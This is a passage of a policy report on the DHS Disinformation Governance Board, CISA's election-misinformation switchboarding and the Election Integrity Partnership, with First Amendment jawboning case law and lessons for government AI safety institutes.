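# The DHS Disinformation Governance Board and CISA's disinformation work as precedents for government AI institutes

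## Background: disinformation policy, free speech law and AI institutes

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced its Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 and terminated it on 24 August that year, after critics had called it an instrument of censorship. DHS also houses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which mainly protects federal computer networks and critical infrastructure but also worked to counter false claims about elections. From 2025 the Trump administration cut that work, also citing censorship. Critics use the term to mean that a government body suppresses lawful speech, either directly or through companies and researchers.

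Both cases are now relevant to government AI institutes, which test advanced AI systems and write technical guidance for the companies that build them. No such institute existed when DHS closed the Board. Some of CISA's harshest critics have since made the same charge against the American institute.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

US officials divide harmful information into misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, together abbreviated as MDM. Misinformation is false information spread without intent to harm, such as an outdated statistic repeated in good faith. Disinformation is false information created deliberately to mislead or harm, such as a batch of fake reviews. Both examples come from a chart in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Information Disorder* (2022). Malinformation is factual information used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. CISA's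 *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation* gives the example of a video edited to remove important context.

Malinformation drew the most suspicion because the term can cover true statements. Anyone can check the facts when an official calls a claim false, but deciding whether a true claim lacks context, or why someone made it, is a matter of judgement. Most political argument consists of choosing some facts over others, and could therefore be said to lack context.

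A column on the news site AllSides, *The Crusade Against 'Malinformation' Explicitly Targets Inconvenient Truths* (2023), gives the critics' standard example. The columnist had argued that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, exaggerated the evidence for mask mandates, and Facebook attached a warning that the piece was "missing context". The columnist concluded that, by the logic of the three categories, the piece was malinformation. The episode is weak evidence about government, since a private company attached the warning and the columnist chose the word "malinformation". It does show how easily the category stretches to cover a policy argument. The category also includes doxxing, publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment, which hardly anyone defends as debate.

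The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which came out of an investigation of CISA under the Republican chairman Ted Cruz, goes further than the columnist. It treats the whole vocabulary of misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (MDM) as a pretext for silencing Americans the Biden administration disagreed with.

The terms misinformation, disinformation and malinformation have no legal force. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours and declined to recognise any general exception to free speech protection for false statements. The parties to *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over federal contacts with social media companies, settled in March 2026 and agreed in the *Consent Decree* for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana that applying these labels to speech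 does not remove its constitutional protection. The government therefore generally cannot ban a post just because it is false, and officials who worry about false posts have to work by informal means.

### Who moderates, and what government may do

Content moderation means a platform or AI company deciding whether to remove, label, demote, refuse or allow content. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, restrains governments. Social media companies are private and have First Amendment rights of their own, as the free speech group FIRE points out. Facebook was therefore within its rights to put a warning on the mask column, however poor its judgement.

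Government can lawfully respond to disinformation in several ways. It can speak for itself, and the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that officials may favour some viewpoints over others when they do. CISA did this with "Rumor vs. Reality", a web page that answered election rumours under the agency's own name. Government can also give platforms information and make requests of them. *In Jawboning Cases, There's No Getting Away From Contextual Analysis*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that officials sometimes should talk to platforms about users' posts, provided they do so without coercion. Even the 2026 settlement, which the Trump administration signed, leaves officials free to give platforms information and to call posts wrong, as long as they make no threats. Finally, government can pay for research, though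 critics dispute how far this power extends when the recipients also rate news outlets.

### Persuasion and coercion

The legal distinction between government requests and threats goes back to a Rhode Island campaign against paperbacks. In 1956 the state legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to seize or ban anything. Its members reviewed books and magazines, voted on which were "objectionable" for readers under eighteen, and wrote to distributors on official stationery. In the letters, the Commission asked for cooperation, usually reminded the recipient of its duty to recommend prosecutions, and mentioned that local police had the list. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 letters. Silverstein would stop filling orders for the listed titles, collect unsold copies from shops and return them to the publishers. A police officer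 usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The list included the novel *Peyton Place*, and the state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed titles were not legally obscene.

Four New York publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the letters, but the Court accepted the finding that his compliance "was not voluntary", because people do not lightly disregard officials who hint at prosecution. It also objected that the Commission gave publishers no hearing and no route to a judge before it listed a book. The case matters for what came later because it showed that a body with no formal powers can still censor, and because the publishers could prove every step from the letter to the removal of copies from the shelves.

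The Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through some of those companies, and some of the policies broke New York law. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 that her department would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters encouraging every firm she supervised to review its ties to the NRA.

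All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a group as forcefully as she likes, but she may not do anything that a listener could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. The same rule covers offers of leniency. Lower courts had been weighing four factors: the official's wording and tone, her regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The justices called these factors helpful guideposts but declined to treat them as a checklist.

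The ruling in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* came at the pleading stage, where courts take a plaintiff's allegations as true, so it did not establish what Vullo did. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the suit in 2025, according to an online encyclopedia entry on the case. The dismissal did not change the rule, which the director of the Knight First Amendment Institute summarized for PBS by writing that officials must influence platforms "with arguments, and not with threats".

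Jawboning is informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech. Some people use the word more broadly than others, which causes a good deal of confusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jawboning and the First Amendment* includes efforts to persuade and cajole as well as to strong-arm, and treats some of them as a legitimate part of governing. FIRE uses the word more narrowly, for officials who bully companies by using their power or threatening to use it. An official's email asking a platform to take down a post is jawboning in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense only if the official backs the request with power or a threat.

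Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, describes complaints of jawboning against both Biden officials and, more recently, Trump officials. The newer complaints include one about the warning by the Federal Communications Commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, that companies could deal with the comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". In June 2026 Cruz and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue over coercion or attempted coercion of social media companies, broadcasters and providers of AI systems. The bill addresses two obstacles to such suits described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights Against Government Jawboning*: the relevant messages are private, and courts dismiss cases once officials leave office.

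### Three versions of the censorship charge

Critics tend to make three different accusations under the one word "censorship", and each needs its own proof.

The coercion version holds that officials threaten companies into removing speech. To prove it, a plaintiff needs roughly what the Rhode Island publishers had: an official with some leverage, a message that a reasonable recipient would take as a threat, and a removal that followed from the message. It is hard to prove that a message caused a removal on social media, because platforms remove many posts under their own rules. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (formerly *Missouri v. Biden*), the Supreme Court reversed an injunction against federal officials, largely because the plaintiffs could not tie the platforms' decisions to government messages. The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms.

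In the cooperation version, the government makes no threat. The company welcomes the government's help, and critics object that the two together do what the government could not do alone. The usual example is CISA's switchboarding, in which the agency forwarded officials' reports of suspected false election posts to social media companies. The legal question becomes when a private company's own decision counts as an act of the state. NetChoice, a trade group for the platforms, insists on keeping this question separate from the one about threats. *Bantam Books* is about the government's conduct, while *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, is about when a private party's conduct becomes the government's.

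Proof of contact is therefore not enough to establish the cooperation version. A critic would need to show that officials in effect made the decisions, for instance that a company removed whatever they flagged or replaced its own standards with theirs. Frequent refusals by the company would count heavily against this version.

The funding version concerns government money for outsiders who label speech. Younes (2024), a lawyer for the conservative outlets the Daily Wire and the Federalist, described it in testimony to Congress. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which was meant to counter foreign propaganda, had funded and promoted tools against misinformation. Two of the organisations it supported, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, also rated the reliability of news outlets and gave the ratings to advertisers. Younes said this reduced her clients' revenue and reach.

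To prove this, a plaintiff must show that the grant paid for the rating and that the rating caused the lost income. The outlets' case was weak on the first point. NewsGuard declared that no State Department money had paid for its ratings of domestic media, according to DiResta's *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (2026). The plaintiffs replied that the government was still responsible because it had supported the firm's foreign work and promoted its products. DiResta is not neutral in this dispute, since she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that critics accuse of taking part in the censorship, but her account of the procedure is easy to verify. No court ruled on the plaintiffs' theory. The State Department settled in April 2026 and agreed not to use technology to knowingly "suppress, censor, demonetize, or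 downgrade" Americans' protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026).

The Senate committee accuses CISA of pressuring companies and then of outsourcing the work to nonprofits. It conflates the two accusations, although evidence for one does not support the other.

### What an AI institute does

An AI safety institute is a government office, staffed largely by technical people, that in most countries has no power to license or fine anyone. Its main work is model evaluation, the structured testing of an AI system's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour. Developers sign agreements that give the institute access to their models, sometimes before release. The institute also writes voluntary guidance for companies.

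NIST's fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024) gives a fair sample of the institutes' work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute, published it to mark the first meeting of a network of such institutes. It describes a joint test by the American, British and Singaporean institutes of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, covering general academic knowledge, ability in several languages and the tendency to hallucinate, or state invented things as fact. One lesson was that small differences in method can change the result. The US institute also published voluntary guidance on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, impersonation and fraud, and set up a taskforce with other departments, including DHS, to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber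 risks.

An institute's evaluation tests what a model can do or will do when asked. The institute gives the developer the results, and no user's post is removed. This is very different from asking a platform to act on a post, where the company decides whether a particular person's statement stays up.

The difference is smaller where an institute's work affects what a model refuses to write, because refusal is also a form of content moderation. The research agenda in the fact sheet includes safeguards to stop models from generating harmful synthetic content. Few people object to safeguards against child sexual abuse material and fraud, which are crimes. A safeguard against a vaguer harm would be more contentious, since it would apply to every user at once and leave no deleted post for anyone to sue over. The Senate committee wants Congress to prevent this in advance, with limits to keep federal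 AI programmes, including the US institute, which it names, from curtailing speech in the name of "so-called harms". Of the three accusations, cooperation fits an institute best, because an institute has little to threaten a company with. Rhode Island's commission also had no formal powers, but the police followed up its letters.

### The bodies and their dates

- **Global Engagement Center** (State Department): set up in 2016. Congress ended its funding in late 2024, and the department wound down its successor office in April 2025.
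- **CISA** (DHS): Congress passed the law creating it unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 16 November 2018. The cuts to its disinformation work began in 2025.
- **The Board** (DHS): announced in April 2022, terminated on 24 August 2022.
- **The US institute** (Commerce Department): announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.
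- **The UK institute**: launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- **International Network of AI Safety Institutes**: first met in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members.

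## The Disinformation Governance Board, April to August 2022

### How DHS designed the Board

By 2021 several DHS agencies were separately countering false information. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) countered smugglers' false claims to migrants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) corrected rumours after hurricanes, and CISA dealt with false claims about elections. On 13 September 2021 Robert Silvers, the under secretary for policy, and Samantha Vinograd, a senior adviser, sent Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas a memo on how to organise this work. He could leave the agencies to run it themselves, roughly as they already did. He could create a governance board to set minimum safeguards for free speech, privacy and civil rights, while the agencies kept control of operations. Or he could appoint a coordinator, modelled on the department's counterterrorism coordinator, to oversee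 operations as well. Silvers's office recommended the governance board, and Mayorkas chose it on 29 September.

The memo became public the following June, when two Republican senators, Grassley and Hawley (2022), released it with other internal papers from whistleblowers. In it, Silvers and Vinograd had foreseen much of the trouble ahead. They warned that the choice of topics "must be protected from perceptions of politicization" and that DHS should not try to be "an all-purpose arbiter of truth". They said it should act only where there were "clear, objective facts", and gave medical evidence about COVID as an example. But they also listed disinformation about the efficacy of masks as a threat to homeland security, although the evidence on masks was in dispute, including in the column that Facebook had labelled.

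Silvers and Jennifer Daskal, a senior department lawyer, sent Mayorkas the charter to sign in a memo dated 31 January 2022. DHS says he signed it in February, and Grassley and Hawley give the date as 24 February. The Department of Homeland Security (2023) later released the memo and the charter under freedom of information law.

### What the charter allowed

The policy office and the general counsel's office would co-chair the Board. Nine other parts of DHS had seats, among them CISA, FEMA, CBP, the intelligence office, the privacy office and the civil rights office. The members would meet at least once a quarter for two years, seek consensus, and vote when they could not reach it. A member who thought a decision intruded on their office's legal authority could take it to the secretary in writing.

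The charter gave the Board four main jobs:

- reviewing DHS's existing policies on MDM, including the rules for dealing with companies, nonprofits and universities;
- writing guidance for the agencies on legal compliance, privacy, contracts and grants;
- acting as DHS's point of contact on MDM for state and local governments, companies, nonprofits and the White House;
- looking at the agencies' proposals for funding to counter MDM before they submitted them.

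The agencies remained responsible for operations. The charter gave the Board no power over the public and no authority to give orders to platforms. Its staff would be on loan from other parts of the department. A secretary had created the Board without an act of Congress, so a secretary could also end it without one.

The charter went further than the option Mayorkas had picked. Under the September memo, the governance board's role "would not be prescriptive", it would play no part in coordinating operations, and the agencies would keep their own contacts with technology companies. Under the charter, the Board coordinated those contacts, and its members had to make sure their agencies carried out its decisions. It also became the White House's point of contact for policy on misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (MDM), a job the memo had reserved for a coordinator, an option Mayorkas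 did not choose. Silvers and Daskal presented the charter as the governance board option. DHS later called the Board an internal working group without operational authority, which was right about operations but left out most of the Board's coordinating role.

What appears to be an earlier draft of the charter described the work as "speaker-agnostic", meaning the Board would look at narratives and not at who spread them. The final charter omits this commitment.

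### What the public heard

Mayorkas mentioned the Board on 27 April 2022 at a House Appropriations subcommittee hearing on his department's budget, according to HSToday's same-day report, *DHS Standing Up Disinformation Governance Board Led by Information Warfare Expert*. The department's inspector general later placed the announcement at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, where Mayorkas testified on 28 April. Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on Russian disinformation at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, separately confirmed that she would be the executive director, tweeting "Cat's out of the bag".

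Early coverage described a board that would "coordinate countering misinformation", with a focus on irregular migration and Russia. That description fitted the agencies' work better than the Board's, and it left out the speech and privacy safeguards that were supposed to be the Board's main purpose. Hawley quoted the phrase in a letter to Mayorkas the next day as evidence of an "apparent broad mandate".

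DHS did little to correct the impression. *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* (2022), from Georgetown University's Free Speech Project, cites a Washington Post report that nobody had briefed congressional committees or their staff before the launch. A week later, Seitz and Merchant of the Associated Press still found "little credible information" about the Board and linked this to the speed of the attacks.

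On 2 May DHS published a fact sheet that acknowledged "confusion about the working group, its role, and its activities". The Wall Street Journal noted that the text did not name the Board until halfway through. DHS promised quarterly reports to Congress and said it would ask the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, how to counter disinformation while protecting free speech. On 4 May Mayorkas told a Senate committee that the Board would develop "guidelines, standards, guardrails" for the agencies, and admitted that the department had not been open enough. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact about a week after the fact sheet still wanted more concrete information. Much of that information was in the Board's charter, which Grassley and Hawley published on 7 June.

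Meanwhile, a theory spread that DHS had set up the Board because Elon Musk was buying Twitter. Hawley hinted at this in his letter by asking why DHS announced the Board directly after the purchase. DHS answered that the two were unrelated and that Mayorkas had signed the charter in February. The papers the senators released support DHS's account, since the options memo dates from the previous September.

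### The objections

Critics of the Board often made several complaints in one breath. The complaints differ a good deal in strength.

The name was the easiest target. Two days after the announcement, the far-right activist Jack Posobiec called the Board a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *1984*, and the label stuck. In the charter, "governance" means governing DHS's own conduct, but without that context "Disinformation Governance Board" sounds like a board that governs disinformation, and therefore speech. Objections to the name don't show what the Board would have done, but DHS chose the name and had at least two months between signing the charter and launching the Board to reconsider it.

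A better complaint was that the Board's mission was vague. This was fair in the week before the fact sheet came out, and it is still partly fair given the charter. DHS limited the Board to MDM "that threatens homeland security", but the department's responsibilities include elections, epidemics and the border, so the limit excludes little. MDM also includes malinformation, which can be true. Grassley and Hawley asked who at DHS would decide that a given news story qualified, and the charter does not specify this.

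Others objected to placing the Board in DHS. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that judging truth was "nowhere near the mission of Homeland Security". DHS replied that it had been doing such work for nearly ten years, under presidents of both parties, and gave examples that are hard to object to. For example, during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, FEMA corrected false reports about drinking water and the location of shelters.

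The more serious version of this complaint concerns police power. DHS houses the Secret Service, CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and its intelligence office had a seat on the Board. A company that hears from such a department may find a polite request hard to refuse, whatever the sender intended, as the wholesaler did in *Bantam Books*. None of the released papers shows the Board making such a request, and it had little time to make one. The problem also predated the Board, since DHS agencies had been talking to platforms for years.

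Hawley and Grassley also collected Jankowicz's past statements. In 2016 she had tweeted in horror about a supposed secret server linking Donald Trump to a Russian bank, a story that did not hold up. She had said that people should view the laptop of Hunter Biden, the president's son, as a "Trump campaign product", and major newspapers later verified material on it. She had also praised a podcast by Christopher Steele, who compiled a discredited dossier on Trump, for its "historical context". Her statements about the server and the laptop were legitimate to question because her job concerned false information. Much of the rest of Hawley's list consists of political opinions, such as her view that racism in America is systemic or her worry about what "free speech absolutists" would do with more platforms, which are little evidence of how accurate she was.

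DHS defended her as a recognised expert who had advised Ukraine's foreign ministry on Russian disinformation in 2016 and 2017 and had testified to Congress and the British and European parliaments. It could also have pointed out that, although Hawley wrote that she was chosen "to lead" the Board, the charter made the executive director responsible for proposing agenda items, running the secretariat and seeing that the Board's decisions were carried out. The two co-chairs presided, and the executive director was not on the list of members. She would have had influence, as the person who prepares the papers usually does, but no power to declare anything false.

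Some of the opposition came from outside the Republican Party. On 3 May Protect Democracy (2022), a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, wrote to Mayorkas together with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute. All three later welcomed the recommendation to drop the Board. The Knight Institute accepts some contact between officials and platforms, so critics could oppose the Board without regarding all such contact as censorship. CyberScoop's *DHS plans to overhaul disinformation efforts to ‘increase trust with the public’* reported that scholars of disinformation also worried that partisan politics could capture a formal government body for labelling falsehoods. People could share that worry whether or not they trusted the Biden administration, because a later administration could inherit the body.

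On the right, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Raises Free Speech Concerns Over DHS’s Newly Announced Disinformation Governance Board* (2022) similarly argued on 29 April that officials have long used the power to define misinformation to silence opponents. Twenty Republican state attorneys general threatened to sue Mayorkas if he did not disband the Board.

### The pause and Jankowicz's resignation

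Much of the abuse Jankowicz faced had nothing to do with the charter. After Posobiec's tweet, his followers sent a flood of abuse, most of it aimed at her. The Free Speech Project, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes a Fox News personality who questioned her taking the job while pregnant and a podcaster who called her "mentally ill" and used an antisemitic insult, although she is not Jewish. Critics passed around a video of her singing about disinformation to a tune from *Mary Poppins*. She received death threats. She defended herself online until DHS officials advised her to keep quiet, so the Board's best-known figure could not explain it at the height of the attacks.

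On 18 May, three weeks after the announcement, DHS paused the Board and accepted Jankowicz's resignation. The department said that the Board "was never about censorship or policing speech in any manner". Jankowicz told CNN that she left because the Board's future was uncertain. In CNN's *DHS shuts down disinformation board months after its efforts were paused* (2022), she also blamed an "information vacuum" at the launch, which she thought had steered critics towards her personal life. According to Reason, she told NPR that everything people might have heard about the Board was either wrong or "a flat out lie".

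The claim that the Board would police citizens' posts was false, judging by its charter, but it was true that the Board would deal with social media companies. Jankowicz's own office had been preparing to do so.

She sued Fox News for defamation in 2023, and a federal judge in Delaware dismissed the suit in July 2024.

### The senators' papers and the Twitter meeting

Grassley and Hawley argued in their letter of 7 June that Mayorkas had misled the Senate. He had described the board as a working group that would write guidelines, but they saw it as a "central hub, clearinghouse and gatekeeper" for the government's response to whatever it chose to call disinformation.

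Their best evidence was the charter's text on funding and outside contacts. They also had a DHS playbook on MDM about Ukraine, dated 14 February 2022, which described the Board as a mechanism for discussing "threats, assessments, response actions, and engagements". The playbook suggested giving information to technology companies so that they could remove content "at their discretion and consistent with their terms of service". Of everything in the release, this suggestion comes closest to supporting the charge that DHS censored speech by cooperating with companies. It contains no threat, but it shows that DHS expected companies to remove some content based on the information it shared.

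The document that drew the most attention was a set of draft briefing notes for a meeting on 28 April, the day after the launch. Silvers was to meet two Twitter executives, Nick Pickles and Yoel Roth. Jankowicz was the staff member responsible for the notes, which describe the meeting as a chance to discuss "operationalizing public-private partnerships" between DHS and Twitter. Silvers was to introduce the Board, thank Twitter for taking part in CISA's exchanges on election security, invite the company to join new "analytic exchanges" on domestic violent extremism and irregular migration, and ask what kinds of data it would find useful.

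The notes are marked "TBC" and have blanks where the length of the meeting and some participants' names should be. Grassley and Hawley acknowledged that they did not know whether the meeting took place. The talking points include no request that Twitter remove a post or suspend an account, and no mention of a consequence for refusing. The senators relayed a whistleblower's allegation that DHS may have hired Jankowicz for her contacts at Twitter, but the only related detail in the notes is that both executives knew her.

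The notes do not show coercion or, by themselves, censorship by cooperation. Showing the latter would require knowing what passed through the exchanges and how Twitter responded. But the notes do cast doubt on the idea that the Board was purely internal. DHS had told Hawley that it discussed the creation of the Board with no outside entity before the announcement, and a meeting on 28 April would be consistent with that. But a working group whose first plans include regular exchanges with a social media company, on subjects as contested as migration, is doing more than writing guardrails for colleagues. Mayorkas could have explained and defended those exchanges in his testimony on 4 May. Because he stressed the guardrails, the plans looked like something the senators had uncovered.

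### The review and the termination

A subcommittee of the Homeland Security Advisory Council conducted the review. Its leaders were Michael Chertoff, who had run DHS under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, deputy attorney general under Bill Clinton. The subcommittee's leadership was bipartisan, but the council was not independent of Mayorkas. The Washington Examiner's *DHS advisory council recommends shuttering beleaguered Disinformation Governance Board* (2022) cites the Washington Post as reporting that he had picked most of the council's 36 members. Silvers said the review covered how DHS could best address disinformation while protecting free speech, and how it could be more transparent and win trust. He did not explicitly include whether the Board should exist, but the subcommittee answered that first. On 18 July it announced that "at this point" it had concluded there was no need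 for a Disinformation Governance Board.

The full report followed on 24 August, and the council approved it unanimously. It confirmed that there was "no need for a separate Disinformation Governance Board" but called the underlying work of the DHS agencies "critical". According to *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board* (Curi, 2022), the reviewers thought DHS needed to be able to identify, analyse and sometimes address incorrect information, especially where it endangered public safety or came from foreign governments. They wanted better tools for spotting deepfakes, which are videos altered to show real people saying or doing things they didn't. They also wanted the intelligence office to become the main channel for warnings about disinformation from other agencies. Chertoff described the limits of this role to reporters, saying that DHS officials "don't have a red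 pencil to correct everything in the world that's not true" (The Washington Times, 2022).

Mayorkas terminated the Board and rescinded its charter the same day.

The two findings are consistent if the Board's jobs are considered separately. Its public justification was to protect free speech, privacy and civil rights. In a written reply to the department's inspector general that summer, Silvers noted that four existing offices, including those for privacy and civil rights, already had legal duties to do this. A separate board was convenient for that purpose but not necessary, and by July it had become a political liability.

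DHS did lack coordination, however. Two weeks before the termination, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022) reported that the department still had no common strategy. Officials elsewhere in the intelligence community did not know whether CISA or the DHS intelligence office was in charge. The auditors finished their fieldwork before the Board existed and did not assess it, but they described the problem it was meant to solve. The reviewers recommended giving part of the job to the intelligence office, which did little to address objections to placing the Board in a security department.

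Mayorkas had more to lose by keeping the Board than by closing it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in May that people working against online election disinformation feared the rollout would lose them bipartisan support. When DHS announced the pause, it suggested that the Board had become a distraction from duties such as protecting elections. No law required the Board, no outside constituency was asking for it, and the agencies could carry on without it. The review also let Mayorkas close it on the advice of a Republican predecessor instead of conceding to Hawley.

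### The launch, the leader and the mission

The Board may have failed because of a bad launch, the wrong hire, or its purpose. Jankowicz mainly blames the launch, and the launch did do damage. Publishing the charter on 27 April would have ended the claim that the Board would monitor citizens, or at least made it harder to repeat. But Grassley and Hawley were more alarmed after reading the charter, and the three civil liberties groups still welcomed the end of the Board in July, six weeks after the senators had released the text. Better communication might have kept the Board going longer, but it would not have removed the objections to its role in dealing with companies.

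The choice of Jankowicz mattered less than the coverage of her suggests. She and her old tweets gave critics an easy target, which largely explains why the Board collapsed in only three weeks. But Americans for Prosperity's objection did not depend on her, and when she resigned nobody of note proposed trying again with a different director. Republicans Mike Turner and John Katko, the ranking members of the House intelligence and homeland security committees, responded to the suspension by calling the Board "a political tool to be wielded by the party in control", an objection that would apply under any director. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #6* (2025) records that as late as May 2025 the Republican senator Eric Schmitt asked the Justice Department to investigate Daskal, the lawyer who had sent Mayorkas the charter and whom the group lists as a former co-chair.

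The Board's mission seems to be the main reason it was abolished, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the agencies had the same mission and kept it in 2022 with the review's approval. CISA had gone much further than the Board in its dealings with platforms, and its work continued after the Board ended. The Board gave the mission a single, visible home, had the contested word "disinformation" in its title, and had no other function that anyone would miss. A hostile senator could demand its abolition and get it without affecting the agencies' work on hurricane rumours or smugglers.

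This protected the agencies only temporarily. Within months The Intercept, an investigative news site, published documents on DHS's wider contacts with social media companies. Reason, a libertarian magazine, compared that reporting with Jankowicz's denials and concluded that the government was "actively involved in policing disinformation" after all. By then the Board no longer existed, and the critics turned to the agencies that had been doing the disinformation work.

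## CISA's work on false election claims, 2018 to 2024

### From voting machines to rumours

CISA inherited its election work from an older part of DHS. On 6 January 2017, Jeh Johnson, President Obama's Secretary of Homeland Security, designated election infrastructure as critical infrastructure, a category that includes dams, power stations and hospitals. The designation covered physical and technical assets: polling places, storage sites, counting centres, registration databases and voting machines. The DHS directorate responsible for protecting them became CISA when Congress renamed and strengthened it in November 2018.

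The lawmakers and officials who promoted the bill described it as a reorganisation of existing cybersecurity work. In the statements that the Senate Commerce Committee later collected, none of them mentioned what Americans say online. But DHS had already begun working on false claims. In March 2018 it created the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force to deal with disinformation about election infrastructure before that year's midterms, and the task force soon became part of CISA's Election Security Initiative. Congress had not given CISA this job or told it to stop. Officials argued that the job followed from protecting elections. The advisory panel that reviewed the Board in 2022 wrote that disinformation "undermines confidence in the security of U.S. elections".

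Apart from the "Rumor vs. Reality" page, CISA did most of this work in meetings and emails. From 2018 it organised regular meetings between technology companies, including Facebook, Twitter, Google, Microsoft and Reddit, and officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. Participants discussed threats to the election, the companies' processes for reporting misinformation, and the danger that hackers would leak stolen material to sway voters. The companies also briefed CISA on changes to their moderation rules. Google told the Senate committee that officials "generally did not discuss concerns with specific, individual pieces of content" in these meetings. The companies received reports about individual posts by email.

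### One report, from Maryland to Twitter

As the first step in switchboarding, CISA asked state and local election officials during the 2020 campaign to report posts they believed to be false. An exchange disclosed in *Missouri v. Biden* shows what happened after officials reported posts.

An official at Maryland's state election board emailed a few tweets about mail-in ballots to Brian Scully, the head of CISA's task force, who forwarded the email to Twitter. Twitter replied at once that it would "escalate" the tweets for review. It later confirmed that it had "actioned" them for violating its policies, which can mean adding a warning label or deleting them.

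Only Twitter could act on the tweets. When CISA forwarded posts, it usually included a notice that it would take no action for or against a company because of the company's decision. The justices quoted this notice in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The letters in *Bantam Books* conveyed nearly the opposite. CISA also does not regulate social media companies, although it is part of a powerful department.

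Scully gave the same account in his deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial), saying that the companies decided what to do with the posts under their own policies. He also conceded that they would not have moderated those posts if nobody had brought them to their attention. Cruz's staff emphasized this concession, which shows that CISA's emails had an effect but not that CISA made the decisions, since the companies wrote and enforced the policies.

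Knowing how often the platforms refused would settle the matter. CISA kept a tracker of the reports it forwarded, but the Senate committee complained that the agency would not hand it over. Critics would be expected to pick out exchanges in which the platform acted, like Maryland's, so a few such cases are weak evidence of the general rate.

CISA is harder to defend on whose posts it forwarded. Scully agreed under questioning that his staff did not check whether a post came from abroad or from an American. There was a practical reason not to check, since a false polling date causes a county clerk the same problem whoever wrote it. But Americans have First Amendment rights that a Russian troll farm lacks, and a team with "foreign influence" in its name had led people to expect that it would distinguish between them.

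CISA also tried to make the process less dependent on email. It hired Limbik and one other firm to build trial portals for tracking misinformation. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that gets much of its money from DHS, tried to build another portal where election officials could report posts. None of these got past the test stage, partly because the social media companies said one system could not work across all their platforms.

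### The Election Integrity Partnership

Switchboarding relied on officials to notice false posts, and most election offices had nobody free to look for them. In 2020 some Stanford University students interning at CISA pointed this out to Scully and his colleagues, who raised it with the Stanford Internet Observatory. On 9 July the Observatory presented CISA with a plan for an Election Integrity Partnership (EIP). Stanford and the University of Washington set it up soon afterwards with Graphika, a company that analyses social media, and the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, DC. The interns then worked on the partnership.

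EIP reported posts to the platforms in "tickets". The Senate committee, citing EIP's 2021 report, counts over 600 tickets in the two months before the election and describes them as requests to remove content. The committee does not say how often the companies complied. That figure matters for the cooperation version of the censorship charge, because the number of tickets alone shows only how active EIP was.

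The committee's other complaint is about EIP's ratings. In August 2020 EIP rated Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, TikTok and others on how comprehensive their election rules were. Several companies then tightened their rules, and EIP updated the ratings. The committee concludes that the ratings caused the changes. They may have contributed, but the election was weeks away, and Facebook had announced measures against voter suppression in late 2019, before EIP existed. A university also exercises its own right to speak when it rates companies publicly.

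So the argument depends on whether EIP was really private. The case that it wasn't has some force, because CISA staff helped to identify the gap that EIP filled, heard its plan before it started and shared contacts with it. EIP also wrote in 2021 that no federal agency had authority over election misinformation that came from within the United States, so it looks as though officials found someone else to do what they could not. But neither Scully's testimony nor the emails that the committee published show CISA choosing EIP's cases or telling it what to report. In the summer of 2021, after the election, the National Science Foundation gave the two universities a $3 million grant for research on misinformation. The committee says that the grant made EIP "a true extension of the state", but universities routinely take federal research money without becoming part of the government.

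### The MDM team and its advisers

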